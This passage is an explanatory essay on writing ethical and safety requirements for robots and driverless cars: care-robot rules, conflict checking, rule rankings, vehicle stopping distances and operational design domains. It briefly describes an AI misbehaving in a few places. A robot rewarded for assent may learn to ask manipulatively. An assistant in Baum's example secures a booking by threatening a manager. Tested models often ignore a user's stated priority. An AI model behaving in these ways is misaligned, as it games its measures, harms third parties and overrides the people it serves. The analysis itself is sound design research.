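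None of the three rules has a guard on its trigger. R1 also doesn't limit how long the robot can delay the reminder, so a robot could comply by putting it off all afternoon, which would matter a lot to someone who forgets to eat. R2 has no defeater, presumably because a fire endangers more people than the user, so the robot has to make an emergency call whenever she burns toast. R3's time limit gives the robot four minutes to call, but its defeater forbids calling for four minutes. R2 can require a call during that period, which is one of several ways rules can clash. The principle of autonomy gives no reason to choose four minutes over two or ten.

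A rule can have several defeaters, or "unless" conditions, and their order matters. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives a plain-English example about a healthcare robot. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them unless she is undressed. In that case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. If more than one defeater is true, the last true one in the chain decides what the robot does.

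If she is both undressed and highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains. If someone swapped the two clauses, the robot would keep them closed, even though the conditions and responses in the rule would be the same. So the order of the clauses encodes a judgement that relieving severe distress matters more than protecting her modesty. That judgement may well be right, but a programmer tidying up the code could reverse it by accident.

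### Keeping the value attached to the rule

A finished rule doesn't record why anyone wanted it. The condition "unless she is occupied" could be there to protect her autonomy or just to avoid an annoying voice during a television programme, and the reason matters when someone later wants to change the rule. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, try to keep the reason by first building a goal model, a diagram that breaks down what stakeholders want into smaller goals and finally into tasks for the machine.

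The example is a network of sensors worn on a patient's body that monitors for medical emergencies. Alongside goals such as monitoring vital signs, the model has *normative goals*, each with its own record card. The card for "Vital Signs Consent" lists the principle (autonomy), the proxy (assent or consent) and the sources (medical ethics, and healthcare and data-protection regulations). It also states the condition that must hold, including that the patient has been told what the monitoring is for. Software then uses fixed templates to translate the goals and tasks into SLEEC rules. Anyone who later objects to a rule can trace it back to its card.

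The cards don't guarantee that the translation from English is right. The plain-language definition on this one restricts monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised. The formal version is

∀s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s)

which means that, when consent is full, the system must not use any sensor outside the authorised list. A patient who has given only partial consent falls outside the formula, although the English sentence covers her. Other parts of the model deal with partial consent, so the finished system might still treat her properly. But a stakeholder who approved the sentence would not have approved the formula, and most stakeholders can't read the formula.

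*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) stays closer to ordinary language and deals only with requirements for monitoring people. Whoever writes a requirement must use a fixed sentence structure and choose from 87 verbs. In the paper's example, a system must track a factory worker's location by GPS while he is in a dangerous area. The requirement's writer has to list everyone the monitoring affects, and each of those people picks a value from a standard psychological list of 56 and writes a sentence explaining the choice. The worker picks freedom because he doesn't want the system to identify him, and the manager picks authority because she wants to find out who was accountable after an accident.

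The software then scores, from 0 to 1, how far apart the two values lie on a map of human values. Freedom and authority score 0.55, in the top quarter of possible scores. Pfister and colleagues call the score a naive heuristic for deciding what to discuss first, and warn that a low score doesn't show that people agree.

The language fully captured 66 of 84 requirements that hadn't been used to build it, partly captured 15 and failed on three. In a survey of 17 researchers and engineers, 16 thought the software for spotting conflicts could be useful, although several had trouble writing correct sentences in the language. No one took part as a monitored worker, so the survey can't show whether a worker would feel that "freedom" captured his objection.

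HM-Req would make the home robot's developers list the plumber among the people its camera affects, but it wouldn't specify what the robot should do when he walks in. The goal model would produce a rule for that moment, but only if somebody had already thought of the plumber.

### How slow is cautious?

"Caution" is at least as hard to define as "privacy". On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry five days later. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution", given that it was near a school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby.

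The obvious proxy for caution is keeping to the speed limit. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board's separate investigation, gives the car's speed as 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, so the car met that proxy. But a zone with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet earlier, and children are no more careful just beyond that zone than inside it. NHTSA plans to examine whether Waymo's cars keep to posted limits near schools, among other matters, which suggests that it doesn't regard keeping to the limit as sufficient caution.

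A stricter proxy is that the car should always be able to stop before it reaches a child who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Let *v* be the car's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the rate at which the car then slows down, and *d* the distance to the point where the child appears. The car covers a distance *vt* during the delay. Braking to a halt takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/2*a*. The car stops in time if

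*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

and solving for the speed gives

*v* ≤ √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

If, for example, *d* = 5 metres, *a* = 6 m/s² and *t* = 0.5 seconds, the highest permissible speed is √69 − 3, or about 5.3 m/s (12 mph). With the same braking and delay, a car at 17 mph needs 8.6 metres to stop, so it would still be doing almost 15 mph when it reached the child if she appeared 5 metres ahead. Even a car at 15 mph would need 7.1 metres. These figures don't reconstruct the Santa Monica collision, because the preliminary accounts don't give the girl's distance from the car when she came into view.

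Changing one input at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Inputs | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| As above | 5.3 m/s (12 mph) |
| Child appears 10 metres away | 8.4 m/s (19 mph) |
| Delay of 1 second | 3.8 m/s (8 mph) |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 4.6 m/s (10 mph) |

The delay depends mostly on the machine, though someone has to choose whether to use the typical delay or the worst case. Braking depends on the tyres and the road, but also on how hard the company is willing to let the car brake, since hard braking throws passengers forward and surprises the driver behind.

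The distance *d* depends more on a value judgement than any other input. A child could step out when the car is one metre away, and to stop in time the car would have to pass every parked vehicle at about 3.5 mph, walking pace. Setting *d* at 5 metres protects children who appear at least that far ahead, but accepts that the car may hit a child who appears closer. Few companies would want to state that risk in writing, but any speed above a crawl means accepting some version of it. The inequality reflects another judgement, that the car must stop before touching the child. A designer could instead allow contact below some speed, but would then have to say what injury was acceptable.

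Somebody also has to decide when the limit applies. According to NHTSA's first summary, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the NTSB's later account, which draws on video, she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, then crossed between that car and the SUV in front. A rule triggered by a double-parked vehicle ahead would not have covered a queue. A better rule might keep the car below 12 mph when standing vehicles block the view of the kerb near a school at drop-off time, unless the sensors show that the gaps are empty. It would have to trigger early enough for the car to slow down before the first gap, which a time limit in seconds doesn't ensure.

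Critics could fairly object that a 12 mph limit would hold up traffic and that many human drivers go faster. These objections are a reason to debate *d* in public, with parents and other road users present, rather than leave it to whoever tunes the software.

### Meeting the proxy and missing the value

A robot can satisfy every proxy for a value and still fail the people it serves. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues argue in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* that a system can meet its specified quality attributes without adequately addressing the values behind them. In their example, designers simplify an interface to make it accessible, but exclude people who depended on the removed information. With ALMI, a tired woman might say yes to a call because the robot has asked three times, or because her daughter is standing there. Each time, the measure would be recorded as "true",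 though she had exercised little autonomy. The problem gets worse if a learning robot is rewarded for hearing yes, because it may then learn to ask in whatever way gets that answer.

Herrmann and colleagues want developers to evaluate how the system's actual behaviour realises the values, partly by asking the people affected. This would probably catch the robot that nags, but it's only a partial remedy because survey answers are also proxies, and they arrive after the robot has been in the house for a while. Using several proxies for one value also helps, since a robot is less likely to satisfy all of them by accident. A robot can act only on what it senses, so developers can't avoid proxies altogether, but they can make sure that people examine the ones they use.

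The other objection is that no finite set of rules can cover every case. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing, who made this point about rules for human conduct in 1950. His example was a traffic light that shows red and green at once. Stopping seems safest, but it may cause further difficulty later.

Townsend and colleagues reasonably reply that SLEEC rules only supplement the instructions for the robot's main task. The rules limit what the robot may do and needn't describe everything it does. They are also defaults, so people can add a defeater when they find an exception. This makes the project more modest, but it leaves open when to stop adding defeaters. Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria among the things the field still needs. The rule sets that Getir Yaman and colleagues tested had seven and nine rules, while early discussions with stakeholders suggested that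 real rule sets might need between several tens and a few hundred rules.

More rules won't help when two situations look identical to the robot. The plumber might be lying on the kitchen floor with his head under the sink and earphones in. The robot detects a person on the floor, asks whether it should call for help, and hears nothing. On another day the woman might be lying unconscious in the same place, and the robot again hears nothing. The plumber needs to be left alone and the woman needs an ambulance, but a rule can't treat them differently if it considers only whether a person is on the floor and whether they say yes, or respond at all.

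A better sensor might tell the plumber from the woman by recognising the toolbox or her face. Until the robot has one, somebody has to decide which mistake it should make. Most people would surely rather it called a needless ambulance for the plumber than left the woman without help, but under R3 as first written, the robot would help neither of them.

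## When requirements conflict

A rule that works well alone can become harmful, or impossible to follow, once a robot has to follow other rules as well. People use the word "conflict" for several different problems, which need different remedies:

- Two rules demand incompatible actions, so the robot breaks one of them whatever it does.
- The rules are consistent, but together they forbid something the robot exists to do.
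- Two values pull in different directions, for example when catching more falls requires more filming.
- Norms of different kinds disagree. The law may permit something that good manners forbid and that the user has asked for.

Software can find many clashing rules and blocked purposes, because these are partly matters of logic, but it can't work out how much filming is justified to detect a fall.

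### Two rules that can't both be obeyed

ALMI's rule R2 requires a call to emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but R3 can ban that call for four minutes after a fall if the person doesn't assent. Whether these rules conflict depends on what "within" means, which Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) define in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. A robot meets a duty to act within *n* minutes if it acts at any time from the trigger to *n* minutes later. It obeys a ban of *n* minutes only if it never acts during that period.

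Start the clock when the robot finds the person, and suppose the smoke alarm goes off *s* minutes later. The ban runs from 0 to 4 and the duty from *s* to *s* + 2. The robot has no way out if the ban covers the whole of the duty's window, which happens when

*s* + 2 ≤ 4, or *s* ≤ 2

If the alarm goes off after 1½ minutes, the robot must call by 3½ minutes but may not call until after 4. If the alarm goes off after 3 minutes, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call before the deadline at 5. So the rules clash when the alarm follows the fall within about two minutes. (In their discussion of the example, Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes and say that an alarm at any point in the next three minutes causes the clash. Neither figure fits the rules in their table.)

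They fix this by shortening the ban to one minute. This works whenever the alarm follows the fall, since a one-minute ban can't cover a two-minute window. But suppose the alarm goes off first, the robot spends 90 seconds finishing something else, and the woman then falls and refuses a call. The robot has 30 seconds left to call under R2, but the new ban lasts 60 seconds, so it can't satisfy both. A robot that always called as soon as the alarm sounded would avoid this conflict, but R2 doesn't require that.

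Clashes like these are *situational conflicts*, which arise only after particular sequences of events. Feng and colleagues distinguish them from *vacuous conflicts*, which arise every time a rule comes into play. For example, one rule might require a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request while another forbids it to open them until 40 minutes have passed. Someone would probably notice that on the first day. A situational conflict is easier to miss because the rules don't clash until there is a fire.

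Calinescu and colleagues describe two methods for finding such faults before the robot goes into service. One translates the rules into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that interact through events, in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A program called FDR then searches the possible sequences of events. This method compares rules two at a time and detects both conflicts and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

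The other method translates the whole rule set into a form of first-order logic. A program called LEGOS then looks for a history of events that satisfies all the formulas at once. This can expose a conflict that arises only when three rules apply together. Suppose another rule forbids the robot from making calls for 90 seconds after the woman's phone rings. She falls and refuses help, and 15 seconds later the smoke alarm goes off, so the robot must call by 2 minutes 15 seconds. The shortened ban after the fall blocks the first minute. If her phone rings at 55 seconds, the other ban runs until 2 minutes 25 seconds. The robot could have called in time under either ban alone, but together they block the whole period between the alarm and the deadline.

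LEGOS also checks for *over-restrictiveness*, where the rules exclude behaviour that people want, and *insufficiency*, where the rules allow behaviour that people want to prevent. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that turns the program's proofs into readable diagnoses and highlights the cause of each problem, so that lawyers and nurses can see which words they need to discuss.

Feng and colleagues tried the logical method on nine systems, including ALMI, which has 39 rules, and found 62 problems in 233 rules. The eight stakeholders who wrote and corrected the rules were co-authors of the paper, although none of them had developed the method, so people outside the project might find the diagnoses harder to use. The search also leaves out one class of situational conflict, so finding no problems is some evidence, but not proof, that the rules are free of conflicts.

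### Rules that block a rescue

As first written, R3 treats an unconscious woman's silence as a refusal, so no rule requires the robot to call even after the four-minute ban ends. R3 doesn't conflict with any other rule here, and the robot can obey every rule while leaving her on the floor.

The repaired rule, R3′, adds a measure of whether the person is responsive. When the robot detects someone on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person is responsive and doesn't assent. In that case, calling is forbidden for one minute.

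| Person on the floor | R3 | R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Refuses | No call for 4 minutes, then the robot may call but needn't | No call for 1 minute, then the robot may call but needn't |
| Doesn't respond | Same as for a refusal | Call within 4 minutes |

R3′ needs a capability that the original design lacked. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned model to check for a response. However, if a plumber wearing earphones doesn't hear the question, the robot would call an ambulance needlessly.

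The repair doesn't cover a person whose condition changes. In Feng and colleagues' definitions, the robot checks a rule's conditions when the trigger occurs. If the woman says "no, I'm fine" and loses consciousness half a minute later, the ban still lasts its full minute and no duty to call replaces it, unless the detector reports her again.

LEGOS can detect that rules block a purpose only if somebody has written the purpose down. Feng and colleagues give an example with two rules that may seem reasonable. A robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and it must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. If stakeholders also want the robot to stay with the person for at least half an hour, the rules make that impossible, because the robot has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. LEGOS could not detect this conflict unless the half-hour requirement were written down too. In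 ALMI's case, somebody had to think of an unconscious person before any software could show that the rules left her without help.

Correcting one fault can also change how much protection a value gets. Shortening the ban from four minutes to one solved most of the fire problem, but the robot must now respect a conscious woman's refusal for only one minute, even when there is no fire. The four-minute ban could have stayed if the smoke alarm had been given priority over her refusal. Calinescu and colleagues give it that priority in their account of ALMI's guardrails, which are components separate from the main controller that check its actions while the robot runs and can block them. They also describe the guardrail for R3′ as preventing the call unless the person assents, without mentioning responsiveness. An engineer who implemented that description literally would bring back the original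 fault.

### When the values themselves compete

In their network of body-worn medical sensors, Silva Junior and colleagues found a conflict that better rules wouldn't have settled. A patient switches from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking her vital signs outdoors. Her new consent profile forbids further tracking, but the goal of monitoring her vital signs requires it. The checking software identified the two rules and the situation in which they clashed, but it couldn't determine which should take priority.

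Two requirements engineering experts and the system's engineer then negotiated a solution. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The group agreed that the system would keep collecting data but anonymise it and transmit it differently, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking. This may be a sensible compromise, but no patient took part, and the requirement they removed was the one that protected the patient's decision.

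Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish *hard ethics*, constraints such as safety that nobody may negotiate away, from *soft ethics*, values such as privacy and autonomy that people may trade off within limits. The distinction is useful, but sorting values into the two groups already decides much of the outcome. It also fits this case badly because the consent goal rests partly on data-protection regulations, and classing privacy as soft doesn't make a legal duty negotiable.

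### Putting rules in order

Another approach is to accept that a machine will sometimes have to break a rule, and to decide in advance which one. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for driverless cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function *r* that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations.

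How a rule measures violations affects what a self-driving car does after breaking it. If a speed-limit rule gives a violation score of 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has already gone too fast can't reduce its score by slowing down. If the score is the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner keeps it lower.

A *rulebook* is a finite set of such rules together with a ranking, which may be incomplete. For two outcomes *x* and *y*, *x* is at least as good as *y* if the following holds for every rule *r*:

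if *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranked rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

So wherever *x* does worse than *y* on a rule, it must do better on a more important one. If the ranking is complete, this amounts to comparing the outcomes on the top rule first and using each lower rule only to break ties.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in its lane. Censi and colleagues consider four possible paths, three of which are enough to show the method. On path *a*, the obstacle blocks the car. On path *b*, the car squeezes past inside its lane, and on path *c*, it crosses the lane boundary to leave more room.

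| Rule | Path *a* | Path *b* | Path *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't get blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep clear of obstacles | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the path short | Shortest | Longer | Longest |

If the rule against getting blocked ranks highest and the rule about path length ranks lowest, *b* beats *a*, because it does worse only on length and better on blockage. Path *c* also beats *a*, because avoiding blockage outweighs both the longer path and the crossed line.

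Whether *b* or *c* is better depends on how the two middle rules are ranked. From best to worst, the order is *b*, *c*, *a* if staying in lane ranks above clearance, and *c*, *b*, *a* if clearance ranks higher. If nobody has ranked these rules against each other, neither *b* nor *c* is at least as good as the other, because each does worse on one middle rule without doing better on a higher one. In that case, the rulebook rejects *a* and allows either of the others.

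Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as a strength, because a specification can leave open the details that nobody cares about. But people may also leave two rules unranked because they care a lot and disagree. Majority votes on the rules could form a cycle, as the three housemates' preferences did. A rulebook that recorded all those votes would put the rules on the same level, which wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The car still has to take one path, and in nuTonomy's process the developers fill the gaps until the order is complete, so they end up deciding questions on which the public still disagrees.

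The example also shows how much depends on which requirements rank highest. Getting past a fallen branch may justify crossing a line. But if a company ranked "don't get blocked" above "stop for school buses", its car would drive past a stopped school bus, because in both cases the car breaks a lower-ranked requirement to meet a higher-ranked one.

In one of nuTonomy's simulated tests, ranking the avoidance of at-fault collisions above the avoidance of those caused by others made a crash worse. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed almost 13 metres to stop, so it couldn't avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and crashed at a lower speed.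 With the fault-based ranking, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed. Passengers might not want that ranking, even though a company's lawyers might well prefer it.

Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, and estimated that covering all the road rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They considered the order of nearly all these groups open to discussion, apart from human safety at the top. They thought national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should settle the important priorities after an informed public debate.

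### Telling a robot to change its priorities

Household robots increasingly rely on vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to choose what to do next. These models have no written rulebook but may still have consistent preferences. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests these preferences with 8,707 synthetic household scenes and 59,612 possible actions, about seven per scene. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop up the water or try to comfort her, and neither choice is simply correct.

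When asked for the most appropriate action, the ten models tested tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines. They less often chose actions that protected privacy or sensitive information. This is a worrying default for a machine with a camera in someone's home, even though many people would also put safety first.

Han and colleagues then told each model which value to prioritise. When that value matched the model's default choice, the models picked a correct action 65 to 80 per cent of the time. When it didn't match, they were right only 13 to 25 per cent of the time. The average in these cases was about 20 per cent, no better than choosing at random, and six of the ten models did slightly worse than chance. The instruction did have some effect, since a model that simply repeated its default choice would have scored close to zero.

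Misunderstanding explains only part of this. Han and colleagues asked the models separately which value an action served. Even when a model answered correctly, it followed a conflicting instruction only 16 to 29 per cent of the time. Training helped much more. After the researchers trained one small model on part of the data, its accuracy on conflicting instructions in scenes it hadn't seen rose from 18 to 78 per cent.

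The results are weaker evidence about real homes. Language models wrote the scenes, the actions and the reactions of the imaginary people in them, then derived the value labels from those reactions. Two of the researchers checked samples of the automatic filtering, but nobody asked householders whether an action labelled "privacy" would protect theirs. The trained model's new scenes came from the same process as its training data, so it may have learned what that process labels as privacy. The models chose from a written list and didn't move anything. Most were also small (two to eight billion parameters, where their names give a size), so larger models might follow instructions better.

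Still, the failure matters for anyone who plans to align a robot by talking to it. A woman who tells her robot to put her privacy first might reasonably assume it will. If it runs on one of these models without further training, she would need a separate safeguard that switches off the camera.

### When law, morality and manners disagree

Ranking safety against privacy can mean choosing between two moral values. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, calls such competition within a single domain *value pluralism* and distinguishes it from *normative pluralism*, where the conflict is between whole domains, such as morality, law, social convention and the user's intentions.

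In his thought experiment, philosophers discover the correct moral theory, everyone accepts it, and engineers build it into every robot. A family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back. Under the theory, a machine with no moral standing of its own should help those in greatest need before it runs errands for the comfortable, so the robot has gone to dig wells. It has followed the theory perfectly but is useless to its owners.

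Requirements can conflict even if the true moral theory lets people have their groceries. Baum thinks that morality may not require people to be saints, and that a robot may reasonably give its owner's goals some weight. But the law can still forbid a morally justified act, and a robot that breaks neither law nor morality can still offend people by staring at visitors.

Suppose the woman tells her home robot to film the plumber because she is afraid he will steal something. She wants this, and the law where she lives may allow it, but it is normally rude to film someone without telling him. Whether it is morally acceptable probably depends on how good her reasons are. Putting her wishes first because she owns the robot would ignore the plumber, who never agreed to the robot's rules. Putting the law first would still leave open whether she should film him, because the law settles only what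 she is allowed to do.

Baum also separates the result of a task from the way an agent carries it out. In his example, a man asks a software assistant to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant, and it gets one by threatening the manager. The man is the natural judge of whether he got the table he wanted, but his approval wouldn't make the threat acceptable. This suggests that the woman's wishes should count most in setting the home robot's goals, but less in determining how it treats other people while pursuing them.

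Baum points out that philosophers dispute whether there is a final verdict that takes every domain into account, and that the domains may make demands that no agent can meet together. This is a problem for rulebooks, which rank traffic law, ethics and local driving culture on one scale. A car has to do something, so its software contains some ordering whether or not philosophy can justify one. Baum considers fair and public procedures a promising way to choose, and they could at least produce an ordering that people can defend to each other, even if nobody can show that it is correct.

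### Fixed rankings or judgement on the spot

Ranking requirements in advance lets people argue about the ranking before anyone gets hurt, and it gives a regulator something to inspect. It also lets the system act quickly when there is no time to consult anyone, as when a car is 12 metres from a collision.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that what seems obviously reasonable to people in a particular situation is very hard to write down as requirements. Strict rankings are especially likely to produce unreasonable results, because the smallest gain on a higher requirement outweighs any loss on a lower one. A home robot that strictly ranked safety above privacy would film the bathroom all day to make an unseen fall very slightly less likely.

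Designers can soften a strict ranking of rules by adding a threshold, so that very small risks don't count as violations. They can also put two rules on the same level and add their weighted scores, which Censi and colleagues allow. Both methods help, but choosing the threshold or the weights is then a moral judgement, and a number in a configuration file is easier to overlook than a ranking.

Either the robot's own model or a person could make the judgement on the spot. Han and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on models like the ones they tested, which often failed to act on a priority stated in plain words. A more capable model might do better, but outsiders would still find it hard to check its judgement before the robot went into a home. Silva Junior and colleagues suggest that people could settle some conflicts while the system is running. This could work for a change in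 medical monitoring, where there may be hours to decide, but not for a smoke alarm at three in the morning, which needs an immediate response.

The most defensible approach is probably to fix a short ranking of requirements for conflicts where the harm is severe and there is no time to ask, and to let the people affected decide the rest. The smoke alarm should override the woman's refusal, partly because a fire also threatens neighbours who haven't refused anything. If she has fallen and there is no fire, most of the risk is hers, so she should usually decide if she is able to answer.

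That second choice will sometimes lead to a death. A woman who hits her head may feel well enough to refuse help, then die of the injury that night. Some people would accept such deaths so that people can run their own lives, while others would want the robot to call anyway. After the first minute, R3′ neither requires nor forbids a call, so whoever programs the rest of the robot will decide unless stakeholders add another rule.

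## Stating where and when a system may operate

Rules and rankings like these work only in surroundings similar to the ones they were written for. One precaution is to describe those surroundings in writing and keep the machine out of all others. Engineers call the written conditions an *operational design domain* (ODD).

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, the vocabulary for automated driving published by SAE International, an association of engineers. As reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), it defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving system or one of its features is specifically designed. These can include weather, place, time of day, and things that must be present on the road or absent from it. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a feature that drives only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair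 weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, adds a hierarchical taxonomy of conditions and a format for writing them down. It applies mainly to automation at levels 3 and 4. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines the levels by who does the driving and who provides the fallback. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them, whereas at level 4 the system provides the fallback itself. A level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its ODD would be unlimited.

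Most of an ODD is a list of domain assumptions, taken from K. For example, any argument that a car will stay in its lane depends on the lane markings being good. The ODD makes this assumption explicit and commits the operator to doing something else when it is false. If O stands for the listed conditions and K for the remaining assumptions, the machine needs to satisfy

O, K, S ⊢ R

while the conditions hold, and

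not-O, K′, F ⊢ R′

when they don't. F is a specification for the fallback, K′ is what the fallback assumes about the world, and R′ is a more modest requirement, such as "nobody gets hurt while the robot waits for help".

ODDs don't match K exactly. A top speed of 25 mph often appears in an ODD, but it belongs in S because it limits the machine. Many assumptions that belong in K are also missing from the ODD, because nobody noticed them or because the machine can't check them.

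A short ODD for a pavement delivery robot might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| Mapped pavements and signalled crossings in the town centre | Compare position with map |
| At least 1.2 metres of clear width, no step above 5 cm | Cameras and laser scanner |
| Between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. | Clock |
| No snow, ice or deep standing water | Weather service, cameras, wheel slip |
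| No more than ten people within 5 metres | Cameras |
| A remote operator can answer within 15 seconds | Regular test signal |
| No funeral, march or police cordon ahead | Unclear |

Each entry also adds to the testing. The standards body ASAM notes that the scenarios a vehicle may meet depend on its ODD. It contrasts a low-speed shuttle, whose ODD may include pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system that may need only a dry, divided road. If the robot's developer allows ten people nearby, the developer must show that the robot behaves safely among ten people.

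### Maps, training data and the law

Area is only one condition in an ODD, though people often treat an ODD as just an area on a map. In another of Standardland's examples, a vehicle may drive only inside a set area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. At midnight, it is outside its ODD even if it is still inside that area. Maps can also be wrong, so another assumption is that the map matches the street.

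The training data covers yet another set of conditions. A model may fail outside the context its data came from, as could the fall detector trained in one network of senior homes. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2021) add in *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* that the context can change even if the machine does not move. In their example, a sensor learns to recognise dangerous electric arcs in a switchboard, but the arcs change as the components age.

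Heyn and colleagues connect this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which state roughly that no learning algorithm beats any other on unseen data, averaged over every way the data could have arisen. A model works on a particular street only because the street resembles what its developers assumed. The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which the operator intends to use the machine, and the data provide evidence for some of those conditions. If the ODD includes rain and the training images are all dry, the developer has to collect images taken in rain or remove rain from the ODD.

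The ODD therefore also determines how good perception has to be, and in which conditions. Heyn and colleagues point out that an object detector can meet its promised accuracy and still miss objects. Suppose the delivery robot must detect 99 per cent of the people it meets, and 98 per cent of those people are standing adults. If it detects 99.9 per cent of the standing adults, it could miss 40 per cent of everyone else and still detect 99.1 per cent of people overall. A useful requirement would set separate detection rates for children, wheelchair users and people lying on the ground, in each kind of light and weather that the ODD allows.

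The law may permit a system to operate in more or fewer conditions than its ODD covers. When the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, every street in San Francisco became off limits to the company's driverless cars, although the engineers hadn't changed what the cars could handle. Legal permission can also be too broad. The Austin school district presumably thought so when it asked Waymo not to operate during the hours when school buses were running. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of an industry panel, notes that legal driving isn't always safe, since a car may need to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard.

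### What happens at the edge

Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by reaching what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. If developers can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within the defined conditions, they may have to narrow them.

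A system must detect that it is about to leave its permitted conditions early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and has to cross a road 12 metres wide. The crossing takes eight seconds, so before leaving the kerb the robot must predict that the conditions will hold for at least that long. If it checked only the current conditions, it could find halfway across that it had lost its remote operator, when stopping would be worse than carrying on.

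The choice of fallback depends on what the machine can still do. A filing by Cruise (2024) lists five responses to faults in its cars, in order of severity. With the mildest fault, a car finishes its day's work. With a worse one, it completes its trip under stricter limits and returns for repair. If it can do less than that, it pulls over at a safe place or, failing that, slows gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. With the worst faults, it stops quickly in its lane, which may be one of the more dangerous places to stop.

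The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman explains that under J3016 it means a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky state available. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and for whom, because a stopped robot may be safe for its cargo while forcing a wheelchair user into the road.

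### Funerals and police cordons

Physical conditions can be hard to detect, as a recall of driverless cars over flooded roads illustrates, but the depth of water can at least be measured. A funeral procession may be a line of ordinary cars moving slowly with their headlights on. The purpose of the people in it makes it a funeral, and customs differ between towns and religions. A police cordon may be tape, a patrol car parked across the street, or an officer with a raised hand, and for the first few minutes it may be only an officer shouting. A delivery robot could roll between mourners while staying within limits on its map area, speed and weather conditions.

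These events are also rare, which makes even a good detector unreliable. Suppose one street block in 10,000 contains a procession or a cordon, and the robot's detector catches 95 per cent of these events but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other blocks. Over a million blocks, it would catch 95 of the 100 real events and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

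Whether the robot should stop on such weak evidence depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, *N* the cost of a needless stop and *M* the cost of missing a real event. Stopping is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*N*, or

*p* > *N*/(*N* + *M*)

Given the figures above, the robot should stop if entering a funeral by mistake is more than about 105 times as bad as a needless pause. Perhaps it is, but people have to make that judgement, because even a better camera can't measure how bad each mistake would be.

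The pause can at least cause little disruption. A robot that passes 200 blocks a day will raise about two false alarms, and it could wait each time while a remote operator looks at the picture. Funeral directors and event organisers could also send their routes to the company in advance. This helps with planned events but not with a cordon that went up five minutes ago, and it adds the assumption that somebody remembers to tell the company.

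Koopman reports that before October 2023, numerous incidents involving Cruise's driverless cars on San Francisco's roads caused tension with the city, especially when the cars interfered with emergency responders.

### The Cruise collision

A crash can also take a vehicle out of the surroundings its designers planned for. Heyn and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an accident can change the context drastically and unpredictably, yet the vehicle must still be able to stop safely.

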